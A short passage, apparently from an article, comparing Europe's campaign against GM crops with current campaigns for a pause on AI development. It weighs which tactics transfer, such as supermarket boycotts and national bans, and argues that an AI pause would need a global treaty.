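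Other conditions are less favourable to AI campaigns. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM ingredients, so supermarkets could remove them without annoying them, and the crops' makers then lost their market. But AI companies sell directly to people who like the product. National governments in Europe could block the crops without other countries' agreement, and some did before the European Union acted.

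Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who replied to Harrison, supports GM crops and thought the protesters had the wrong goal, but wanted to learn from their tactics. If he is right about the crops, the campaign achieved its programme but failed the collective goods criterion, since Europeans lost a useful technology and avoided no real danger. The same could happen with AI if the warnings are mistaken.

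The moratorium also kept GM crops largely out of Europe without stopping the technology. Europe grows about 0.05% of the world's GM crops, while American farmers plant tens of millions of hectares. That was enough for Europeans who did not want to eat GM crops, but a dangerous AI system could do harm far from where it was trained. WeMove Europe's petitioners want the EU to lead efforts towards a pause, and the EU could keep some models off its market. But most of the companies they worry about are in the United States and China, so they also need the global treaty they ask for.
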